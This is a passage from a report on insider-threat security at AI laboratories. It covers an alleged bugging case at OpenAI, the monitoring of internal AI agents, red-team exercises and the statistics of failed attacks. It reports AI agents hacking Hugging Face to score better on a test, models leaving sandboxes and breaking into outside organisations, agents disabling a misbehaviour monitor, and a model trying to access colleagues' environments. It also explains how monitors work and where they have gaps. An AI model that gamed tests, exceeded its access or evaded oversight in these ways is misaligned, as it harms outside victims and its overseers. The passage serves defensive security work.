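On 5 October, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room at OpenAI. According to Gioino, company security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board, which they removed. Information Age attributes the search to the FBI. The difference could matter in court, because the US Constitution limits searches by a private company only when the company acts for the government. OpenAI and the FBI were already cooperating, so a defence lawyer could ask whether agents had requested the search. A laboratory's lawyer should agree with the FBI in advance on who will carry out each search.

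Alfozan collected the bag from lost property the next day and reported that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones and several other items. His list did not include the board. He may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to it, but people also don't always report losing a cheap circuit board. Two people should search any bag together and photograph every item, partly to protect themselves against an accusation of theft.

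Some of the most detailed alleged evidence came from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom the complaint does not charge. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to get help building "a continuous audio recorder", encrypting its memory card and making its USB connection "power-only", presumably so that the television would not register a new device. The account shared identifiers and internet addresses with Alfozan's own chatbot account, but prosecutors may still have to prove who typed the requests.

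The requests also mentioned a second and a third unit, but public accounts describe only two boards. The mention of a third is a good reason to search the other meeting rooms, although it does not show that anyone built one.

Gioino reports that it is not known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI itself held the records of the conversations. A laboratory's employees and their families are often its customers too, and an insider-risk team should not read their private chats on its own authority. The lawyer can have the records preserved until investigators obtain a court order.

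The search should also cover the period before the first discovery. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If so, the recording began weeks before the device behind the television is estimated to have been installed. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one recording allegedly involved representatives of a foreign government, and that investigators found AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content.

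In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, in which a person can reveal a training method or a product plan without opening a file.

The evidence came from very different places, and each part leaves something open:

| Alleged evidence | Where it came from | What it leaves open |
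|---|---|---|
| Recorder behind the television | Physical inspection of the room | Who put it there |
| Firmware date of 28 September | Forensic examination of the device | The exact time of installation |
| Presence near the room on ten days | Office cameras | How many others were there as often |
| Questions about rooms and calendars | Logs of an internal AI agent | Why he asked |
| Second recording board | Physical search of his bag | Whether he had used it |
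| Help with building a recorder | Records of a chatbot account linked to his wife | Who typed the requests |
| Recordings and transcripts | His personal computer | How he made or obtained them |

### Whether to watch or cut access

By 5 October the conference room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20 that afternoon. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, so the footage cannot show him planting it, although a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) and Focal News both say it does. Someone might look behind a television for a power socket, but he had no authority to be in the room, and the footage is much stronger evidence than his presence nearby.

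OpenAI could not have obtained it if it had confronted him on 30 September. Waiting meant that a suspected spy could still walk around the office. OpenAI did not disclose when it identified him or whether it had restricted his accounts in the meantime. A laboratory in this position can move sensitive meetings and remove the suspect's most dangerous permissions under cover of an access review for the whole team. If the suspect can copy model weights over a fast connection, the laboratory should cut that access immediately, even if doing so reveals the investigation.

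A company that installs its own hidden camera in California should film without sound, because the state generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it.

Prosecutors say Alfozan planned to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket with his wife and son on 12 October, three days after his arrest, and that the Saudi government had booked the flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A one-way ticket home is not evidence of a crime, but if the FBI had waited another weekend for better evidence, it might have lost the chance to question him or bring him to court.

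### Interviewing the suspect

An interview works best after the team has preserved the records but before it has reached a conclusion. Two people should conduct it, one to ask questions and one to take notes. They should begin with open questions, such as which rooms the person used that week, before showing any footage, because someone who knows what the cameras recorded can make up a story that fits.

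Interviewers should also ask what would confirm the person's account. If an engineer says that the facilities department asked for help with a broken television, one call to the department can check this and may close the case that afternoon. A denial, or a signed statement that the person has deleted everything, also needs to be checked. Google, for example, found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads three weeks after he signed such a statement.

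The company should not pressure the suspect to confess by threatening to call the police, because the threat can make the confession unreliable and create legal trouble for the company. If the FBI is already involved, the company should agree with agents on who speaks to the suspect first. An early company interview could prompt the suspect to wipe a home computer before agents have a warrant to seize it.

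### When to call the FBI

A laboratory should call the FBI early, even without proof, if it suspects a foreign state is involved, if someone may be in danger, if the suspect may leave the country, or if important evidence is on private devices. It needs a contact at the local FBI office before a case begins, because finding the right agent can take days.

Unlike a company, the FBI can search a home and obtain records from other companies with a court's permission. It can also compare a suspect's contacts with intelligence files and make an arrest. OpenAI, for example, could have found the recorder, the footage and the internal queries by itself, but it could not lawfully have searched Alfozan's personal computer without his consent.

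In return, the company loses control over timing and publicity. On the day the complaint became public, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the case to "foreign threats" and a global race for superintelligence. The charge is much narrower and does not require prosecutors to prove that anyone stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign government. It carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. It also covers attempts, which helps prosecutors if they cannot read the memory card.

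The court has changed its position on the risk that Alfozan would flee. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bail, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque.

On 24 November, Judge Tse allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. The engineer had to wear an ankle monitor and stay at home in northern California, according to the Chinese news report *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (凤凰网, 2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade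 secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing was scheduled for 3 December. They cited his contacts with Saudi officials, including an exchange in May in which a member of the royal family told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly replied "100", a common way of agreeing strongly. The royal family member's message could be part of recruiting a spy, but an official hiring an engineer for an ordinary job might write the same thing. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

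### Quiet dismissals and civil suits

Many companies would rather dismiss a suspect quietly than go to court. Dismissal takes days instead of months and avoids courtroom questions about the company's security lapses. Most American employers can also dismiss someone on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. But the person may keep the stolen material, and the next employer may never hear about the case. If a foreign intelligence service was involved, other laboratories are not warned that it might approach their staff.

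As a middle course, a company can bring a civil suit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets it sue in federal court, where it need only show that its account is more likely true than not. A judge can order the return of files within days. But the company must identify the secrets it claims and show that it took reasonable steps to protect them, and the defendant can demand internal documents.

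In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI. Within about a week, a federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

xAI sued OpenAI itself that September, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its staff to get its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. xAI had described what its departing employees did, but had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI told them to take secrets or used what they took. The judge allowed xAI to file an amended complaint, so that ruling did not end the case.

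A company's own logs are usually good evidence against an employee who copied a file, but they do not show what happened at the new employer. The company often cannot get that information unless its complaint is strong enough to reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents. A laboratory that mainly wants its files back may do better to sue the employee quickly, before the files spread.

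### Closing the case

The review should begin with the people the team wrongly suspected. Their files should record that the team cleared them, and the company should delete their private information once the lawyer confirms that no court will need it. The team can then work out which earlier signal it could realistically have acted on.

In the OpenAI case, only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room, but a booking rule does not stop other people from entering. A physical search found what the access controls had failed to keep out. OpenAI has not said publicly why someone looked behind the television, so it is unclear whether a scheduled search worked within about two days or the discovery was luck, made by someone looking for a loose cable, for example.

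A laboratory that searches a room every week would take three and a half days on average to find a recorder planted at a random time, assuming the search never misses one. With monthly searches, the average is about 15 days. Switching off unused USB ports would remove one source of power, though a recorder can run on a battery. Neither measure would catch an employee who records a meeting on a phone and takes it home the same evening.

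## Monitoring the use of internal AI models

Prosecutors say Alfozan used OpenAI's internal AI agent to look up rooms and calendars. Laboratory staff also work with models that can write malicious software or run research for days, and some of these models are more capable than any public one. Ordinary insider programmes do not address the risk that an employee will misuse a powerful internal model, or that an agent with company credentials will do something nobody asked for.

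### How staff could misuse an unreleased model

Employees often have a new model weeks or months before the public does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. During such periods, few outsiders can test the model, and some staff have helpful-only versions without the usual refusals.

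An employee could use an internal model to plan a cyberattack or help develop a biological weapon. They could also have it corrupt the training data, code or tests for the laboratory's next model, which would be hard to spot because changing those files is part of the model's normal work. Less serious misuse is probably more likely, such as running a private business on the laboratory's chips or searching for documents about a colleague.

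How much an internal model helps a criminal depends on what other models are available. If a model that anyone can download would do equally well, a careful employee would run that one at home, where the laboratory keeps no log. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much more internal models would help a criminal than public ones. Laboratories should most closely monitor the models with the largest advantage, usually the newest ones and the versions without safeguards.

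Software that flags dangerous questions is of little use for helpful-only models, because testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan virology experiments. It is more useful to compare each question with the tester's assignment. A biologist assigned to test the model on virology could spend a week asking about viruses, but would need to explain a question about how to get into a bank's network.

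For that comparison, the laboratory needs these records:

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Employee's account, and the agent's own account if there is one | Who started the work |
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were off | How much harm the model could do |
| Full question and answer | What the person wanted and got |
| Files, tools and systems that the model used | What it did besides answering |
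| Project, stated reason and approval | Whether the use fits the person's job |

The servers that run the model should produce these records, since researchers often call a model from their own programs rather than a chat window. The records will contain dangerous answers and private questions, so only a few people should be able to read them.

Random checks are much more likely to catch persistent misuse than a single episode. If 40 testers each ask 200 questions a day, the log grows by 8,000 a day, and a reviewer might read one in a hundred. Someone who asks ten improper questions on one day has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one read. If the person does this every working day for a month, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, assuming the reviewer recognises an improper question on sight.

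Senior staff often have the widest access to internal models and can approve exceptions for themselves. The lab should log their use alongside everyone else's, but someone outside their chain of command should review it. A head of research who wants a model version without safeguards should need approval from someone whose pay and promotion they do not control. Concerns about an executive's use can go to the independent directors who handle other cases against executives. Those directors should also receive a regular count of exceptions granted to senior staff, since a rising number may reveal a problem before any single case does.

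Delaney and colleagues also want developers to tell regulators how many people can query each sensitive model, retrain it or copy its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. They recommend putting this information in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use the details of the defences.

### How an agent differs from a human insider

An AI agent that finds a bug, changes the code and runs the tests needs accounts and permissions, much as an employee does. The two still differ in ways that matter to the people watching them:

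| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes hours or days to search and copy | Can take several actions a minute, all night |
| Number | One person, perhaps with an accomplice | Hundreds of copies at once |
| Motive | Money, conviction, grievance or pressure | May only be trying to finish its task; hard to establish |
| Traceability | Seldom writes down a plan | Often leaves a long record of its actions and reasoning |
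| Deterrence | May fear dismissal or prison | Neither applies |

Nevo's estimate of the chance of a thief among 50 people assumed that they decide independently. Copies of a model share the same weights, so their decisions are far from independent. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of having a flaw that would lead it to steal, the chance that any of 50 copies steals might stay close to 2 per cent, but all 50 could take part in the theft. Copies on different tasks do behave differently, though, and even rare harmful actions can accumulate over many sessions. A rate of one per million sessions would mean about ten in ten million.

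Agents also weaken the behaviour analytics that a laboratory uses to spot intruders. Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, said in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) that hackers who take over an employee's AI account are harder to notice because companies expect agents to work at odd hours. An alert for activity at 3 a.m. would mostly flag agents doing their assigned work.

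Agents leave records that are richer than almost anything investigators have on a human suspect, but there may be too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 39 working years to read them. Investigators from the evaluation group METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI models do much of the reading, and then had to worry about whether the models' summaries were right.

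The written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Investigators should therefore check this reasoning against the record of what the agent did.

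### Should insider rules cover models?

The European Code of Practice counts models among insider threats, but most American rules do not. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from a model with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by a person. They add that models may be the greater danger for now, because organisations already run programmes to monitor people.

These proposals concern US government agencies, but a laboratory could adopt them with few changes. It would test each model under the conditions of its intended job, monitor it for as long as it has access, and decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies it. If the model showed any of that behaviour, staff would cut its access and hold a formal review before restoring it.

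The objection is that comparing models with employees is misleading. Much of an insider threat programme for human staff depends on vetting and punishment. Vetting can examine a person's former employers, debts and conduct under pressure, but a new model has only its training and test results to examine. People who need a salary fear dismissal, and nearly everyone fears prison, but a laboratory has no good reason to expect either threat to restrain a model. A company that treats a passed test like a security clearance could trust an agent far more than the evidence supports. Describing an agent as rogue can also distract attention from the people who gave it its credentials.

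This objection holds for vetting and punishment, but not for most of the programme. Narrow permissions, separate accounts, good logs and fast removal of access work even when the laboratory doesn't know what the insider wants. Testing a model also has advantages over vetting a person, because a laboratory can put the same model through thousands of situations and vary one detail at a time. Anthropic allowed internal use of Mythos Preview only after a 24-hour review, which included checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities.

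Tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise them and behave better than it would at work. Delaney and colleagues list several kinds of evidence about a model's motives, including its behaviour when it appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, past cases of cheating to get a higher score, and studies of its internal workings. They expect such evidence to matter more over time, because increasingly capable models may find weaknesses in access controls and monitoring. If so, laboratories will most need to replace the methods they use to judge employees' motives, which are the part of the human programme that transfers worst to models.

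For now, a laboratory can list agents on the same register as people with sensitive access, but write separate rules for them. Each new version of a model should start again with narrow permissions, since good behaviour by one model is weak evidence that its successor will behave well.

### What happened in 2026

*Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September (Mills, 2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article relied on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

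This figure includes incidents from both real use and internal tests, including tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave. It covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Laboratories carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large total. For example, misbehaviour in 5 per cent of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

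Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. The company had designed the tests so that the model could not complete the task without leaving. Few ordinary coding tasks are like that, so multiplying 1.5 per cent by the number of agents at work in a company would not give a meaningful estimate of how many will try to leave.

The Hugging Face incident also began in a test, but it had a real victim. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. Some people at OpenAI regarded it as a one-off because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. They expected better controls to make later incidents milder. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited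 confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

Tests at companies other than OpenAI have also affected outside systems. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed separate incidents in which models reached outside computer systems during evaluations. A security team has to monitor test environments as closely as the systems that staff use every day, because an agent may be able to reach computers that the staff running the test did not intend it to.

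Other incidents disclosed in September included OpenAI's agents leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users online and a breach of an Australian government website. In October, OpenAI said that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). For a security team, this may be the most worrying disclosure of the autumn, because a monitor's figures are reliable only if the monitor was running. Security teams need an alert for when a monitor stops reporting, just as they need one for when a laptop stops sending logs.

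In response, OpenAI stopped training its coming model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they acted in ways their developer did not intend. eWeek reports that one large run restarted on 28 August under new requirements.

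In late September OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and improvements to the models' behaviour. Stopping expensive training runs is stronger evidence of concern than a policy document, because the company loses time against its competitors, but it does not show that the new safeguards work.

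### What laboratories disclose about their monitoring

OpenAI has published more than most AI labs about how it monitors its internal agents. In March 2026 it described a monitor, built on GPT-5.4, that had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and raised flags within 30 minutes, according to AINews. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that required human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests by staff. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming, LLMBase reports.

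If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people reviewed a moderate alert for about one session in 20,000. Almost all the others received only automated review. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through formal channels. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report what they happen to notice. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would be more informative. Even then, if reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found no problems, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 20,000 sessions out of 20 million.

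Half an hour is fast for a human reviewer, but an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time, and 100 copies take 36,000. A monitor with this delay can find patterns and stop misuse that goes on for days, but the laboratory needs automatic blocks for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly lists blocking safeguards and sandboxes alongside monitoring.

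OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response:

- Activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers inside a model as it works.
- A second model that reviews the agent's behaviour.
- An investigative agent.
- An automated investigation.

Layered monitoring is economical if cheap checks cover most of the traffic and expensive ones examine only what remains suspicious. But activity that an early layer wrongly clears may never reach the later ones, so each layer's miss rate matters as much as the whole system's.

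Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI later widened its monitoring across training, evaluations, internal use and selected external deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

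OpenAI also applies a similar system to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". It regards training models to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

In another test, OpenAI replayed a small set of real internal tasks on which a model had earlier taken unintended actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments, and failed. An insider-risk team would probably want to talk to an employee who did the same. The replay is good evidence of improvement in the few situations OpenAI already knew about, but weak evidence about new ones.

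Public documents are much vaguer about who is in charge than about the controls themselves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical developer's controls from laboratories' publications and the law. The documents gave a fair amount of detail on access limits, monitoring and code review, including a 30-minute delay and human reviewers who examine only a minority of cases in depth. They named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody to decide what agents may access, to report incidents, or to pause or restrict a model. The laboratories may well have such people and not mention them, and the typical developer is a composite, so the finding concerns disclosure and not any one company's practice.

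California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act should reveal some of this information. Both require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law specifies how many agent sessions a laboratory must monitor or how quickly.

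### From an agent alert to the SOC

LLMBase reports that people from two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigate what the monitor flags. Involving both teams is sensible because the cause of an alert is often unclear at first. For example, if an agent running under an engineer's name starts trying to access other employees' machines at 3 a.m., an intruder may have taken over the engineer's account, the engineer may have told the agent to do it, or the agent may have gone beyond its instructions.

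The SOC analyst can begin containment by suspending the agent's credentials and preserving its transcript, before knowing whether the engineer, an intruder or the agent itself is responsible. The instructions in the transcript usually help narrow this down. If the engineer asked for a list of colleagues' files, the case goes to the insider-risk team. If the instructions came from a device the engineer does not own, the SOC treats the case as an intrusion. If the engineer only asked the agent to fix a failed job, researchers who study model behaviour need to see the transcript, and nobody should open a personnel file on the engineer.

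Analysts can do this only if the alert includes the agent's own identity, the employee responsible for it, the model version and every credential it holds. If the agent shares that employee's account, suspending the account also locks the employee out, so an analyst working alone at night may hesitate to do it.

Suspending one agent may not be enough, because if the fault lies in the model, every other copy may have it too. The analyst needs to search at once for the same behaviour elsewhere and be able to reach someone who can stop the model across the company. Stopping it could interrupt the work of thousands of people, so the decision should belong to a named person who is on call at all hours and can make it without waiting until morning. The laboratory should rehearse this procedure and record how long it takes from the alert until the last copy has stopped.

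## Testing the defences with red teams and outside assessors

An announced rehearsal shows how quickly staff carry out a procedure, but not whether they would notice a thief they weren't expecting. A laboratory therefore also has to pay people to simulate a theft without warning staff.

### Four kinds of security test

Companies describe several different exercises as testing their security:

| Test | What happens | Do the defenders know? | What the company learns |
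|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks machines against a list of known flaws | Usually | Which machines need updates or have unsafe settings |
| Penetration test | Specialists look for as many ways into one system as they can find in a week or two | Usually | Whether someone could exploit that system's flaws |
| Security red-team exercise | A team imitates one attacker with one goal, such as copying the weights, for weeks or months | Only a few people | Whether the company would notice and stop that attacker |
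| Joint exercise, or "purple team" | Testers announce each step while the defenders watch their screens | Yes | Which steps leave a record and which raise an alert |

A laboratory with hundreds of unpatched machines should scan for vulnerabilities and fix them before it brings in a red team. Otherwise the team will probably get in through one of those machines on the first day, and the laboratory will learn little. A joint exercise between testers and defenders is often the most efficient way to improve detection, because the testers can repeat a missed step five times in an afternoon while an engineer adjusts the rule.

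AI companies also use "red teaming" to mean testing a model's answers, which none of these exercises does. Anthropic, for example, pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It separately runs penetration tests and a bounty for flaws in its infrastructure. A model could refuse every dangerous question and still be stored on a server where any employee can copy it. When a laboratory reports thousands of hours of red teaming, readers need to check whether the testers were attacking the model's safeguards or the laboratory's own security.

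Laboratories also test how well their models can hack, and in 2026 some of those tests accidentally tested other companies' defences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July, describes how Claude models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by rereading old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the organisations said they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two is a tiny sample, but neither organisation had reason to expect a test, and that condition is hard to create in a planned exercise.

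### Running a red-team exercise

The exercise should imitate an attacker the laboratory has promised to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered employees who had no access to the systems that process weights, so a fair test of that promise starts from such an employee's account. A laboratory that claims to meet RAND's SL3 should let the testers start with a senior researcher's access. A laboratory can also test itself against a stronger attacker, but failing that test would show the limit of its promise rather than break it.

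The testers need something harmless to steal. Engineers can put a file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, in the weight store under the same controls. Copying it produces the same network traffic as a real theft without putting the model at risk. Engineers can also put an invented memo in a restricted folder to test the protection of research methods.

The laboratory should then write rules for the exercise and have them signed by someone with the authority to permit it. The rules should list the systems that testers may not touch, such as those holding users' conversations, and forbid threats or approaches to employees' families. They should also require testers to stop and call a named person if they find a real intruder. The laboratory also needs its cloud provider's permission, because the provider owns some of the machines.

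Written rules may not be enough if the testers use AI agents. Anthropic's models were instructed to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had removed the models' hacking safeguards for these tests. It attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and planned an independent review by METR. The practical lesson for a red team is to have the network block every out-of-bounds system.

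Only about four people should know about the exercise: the head of security, a lawyer, someone on the insider-risk team, and an engineer who can stop it immediately. The analysts on shift should treat whatever they see as real. If they catch the tester, the four should let the response continue as long as it does no harm, but step in before anyone calls the FBI or questions the tester's colleagues. The head of security has an interest in a good result, so the testers should send their report directly to the board committee that handles cases against executives.

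To test defences against insiders, testers should start with an ordinary employee's laptop, password and permissions rather than spend weeks trying to get past the login page. A new account is a poor choice because behaviour analytics has no history for it. The laboratory can open the account a few months early and use it for normal work, or ask an employee volunteer to carry out the test steps from their own account.

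Throughout the exercise, the testers write down the time of each step. Afterwards they compare their notes with the defenders' logs. A hypothetical result might look like this:

| Time | Tester's step | In the logs? | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:05 | Reads another team's research notes | Yes | None | None |
| Day 3, 14:20 | Copies 60 restricted files | Yes | 14:26 | Analyst closes the alert as harmless at 15:10 |
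| Day 8, 11:30 | Asks for access to the weight store | Yes | None needed | Approver refuses at 11:52 |
| Day 9, 23:15 | Starts sending out the dummy weights from a different server | Yes | 23:18 | Analyst blocks the transfer at 23:31 |

With an egress limit of 1 megabyte a second, about 1 gigabyte of a 2-terabyte file, or 0.05 per cent, would have left in those 16 minutes. A board that asked only whether the tester stole the model would hear that the defences had worked, and would not learn that the tester had already taken 60 restricted files or that nobody acted until more than eight days after the first step. The approver rightly refused the request, but the approval rule did not cover a copy on another server.

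Each of these problems needs a different fix. The analyst who closed the alert may have had no quick way to see which project the tester worked on. The lab has to delete the extra copy or apply the same rule to it as to the others. An alert for reading another team's notes might not be worth adding, because so many honest people read them.

Repairs need deadlines, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) offers a possible benchmark. Anthropic's disclosure window for serious flaws it finds in other people's software is now 30 days, down from 90, and the window for other flaws is 45 days. It shortened these periods in response to AI's growing ability to find vulnerabilities. The policy doesn't cover Anthropic's own repairs, but a laboratory that expects others to fix serious flaws in 30 days could reasonably hold itself to the same limit.

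The testers then repeat the steps that succeeded. They should also vary each one, since a rule written after the exercise may catch 60 files copied at once but miss 20 copied a day for three days.

### What ten failed attacks prove

Suppose a laboratory commissions ten attempts to steal the dummy weights and all ten fail. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)^10. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

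(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent. It may well be much lower, but ten attempts are too few to show it:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Defences that fail against one attempt in 20 have about a 60 per cent chance of withstanding ten red-team attempts. If real attackers then tried once a month with the same odds, they would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

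Real exercises give even less assurance than this because the attempts are not independent. The same people make them, with the same habits and blind spots. If a team knows three approaches and tries each about three times, the result is closer to three independent attempts than to ten, and the limit rises from 26 to 63 per cent. A single control may also have stopped all ten attempts, in which case one careless change to it could let them all succeed.

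The attempts are also not representative of real attacks. Hired testers do not bribe or threaten anyone, and their contract ends after some weeks, whereas a foreign intelligence service can wait for years. Other differences make the test harder for the laboratory than a real attack. The testers may start with an account that an outsider would have to steal, and the laboratory may have told them where the weights are. No one can calculate how far these differences offset each other, so the percentage describes only the exercise and should not be reported as the chance of a theft.

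A red team's success is easier to interpret than its failure, because even one success proves that a route existed on that day, whatever the odds of finding it, and gives the laboratory something to repair.

A laboratory can learn more from the same exercises by measuring how many steps the defenders detect and how quickly. If each of the ten attempts has 12 steps, the laboratory gets 120 observations instead of ten. If the defenders notice 90 of them, their detection rate is 75 per cent, with a range of roughly 67 to 82 per cent, though the real range is wider because steps within one attempt are related. The laboratory can also see whether the 30 missed steps happened mostly at night or mostly in the code repositories, and whether the median time to detection is shorter than last year's, even if no theft succeeded in either year.

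### What laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections mentions regular penetration tests, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and red-team exercises that simulated attacks to find gaps. It does not give the number of exercises, the testers' starting access, what they gained access to or how long detection took. Anthropic wanted to bring in outside experts more often and to fix risks sooner after they appear, but published no figure for either.

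Anthropic also holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor examines whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of months. The report is useful evidence that the controls exist, but the audit does not involve a skilled person trying to steal a model.

Testers also need a precise claim to test, because they cannot show that a company has missed a target it never stated. In a comparison of company policies from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic's measures were high-level outcomes without measurable protocols and that OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind referred to RAND's levels but did not specify the measures for reaching them. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai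 or Alibaba Cloud. Some of these documents have changed since, but any policy without specific targets still has this problem.

Bug bounties have produced more public findings than hired red teams, partly because the researchers want credit. Three researchers in India carried out the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies rewarded people who found flaws in their AI agents and then kept quiet about them. Anthropic received one of these reports in October 2025. Paying for a report gets the flaw fixed, but customers who don't hear about it cannot check whether anyone used it against them before the fix. Anthropic's silence also fits badly with the deadlines it sets for other companies.

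A laboratory learns little about insider threats from bug bounties. Participants don't get an employee's laptop, and companies pay them for finding flaws, not for measuring how long the SOC took to notice them.

### The 12-hour break-in at Anthropic

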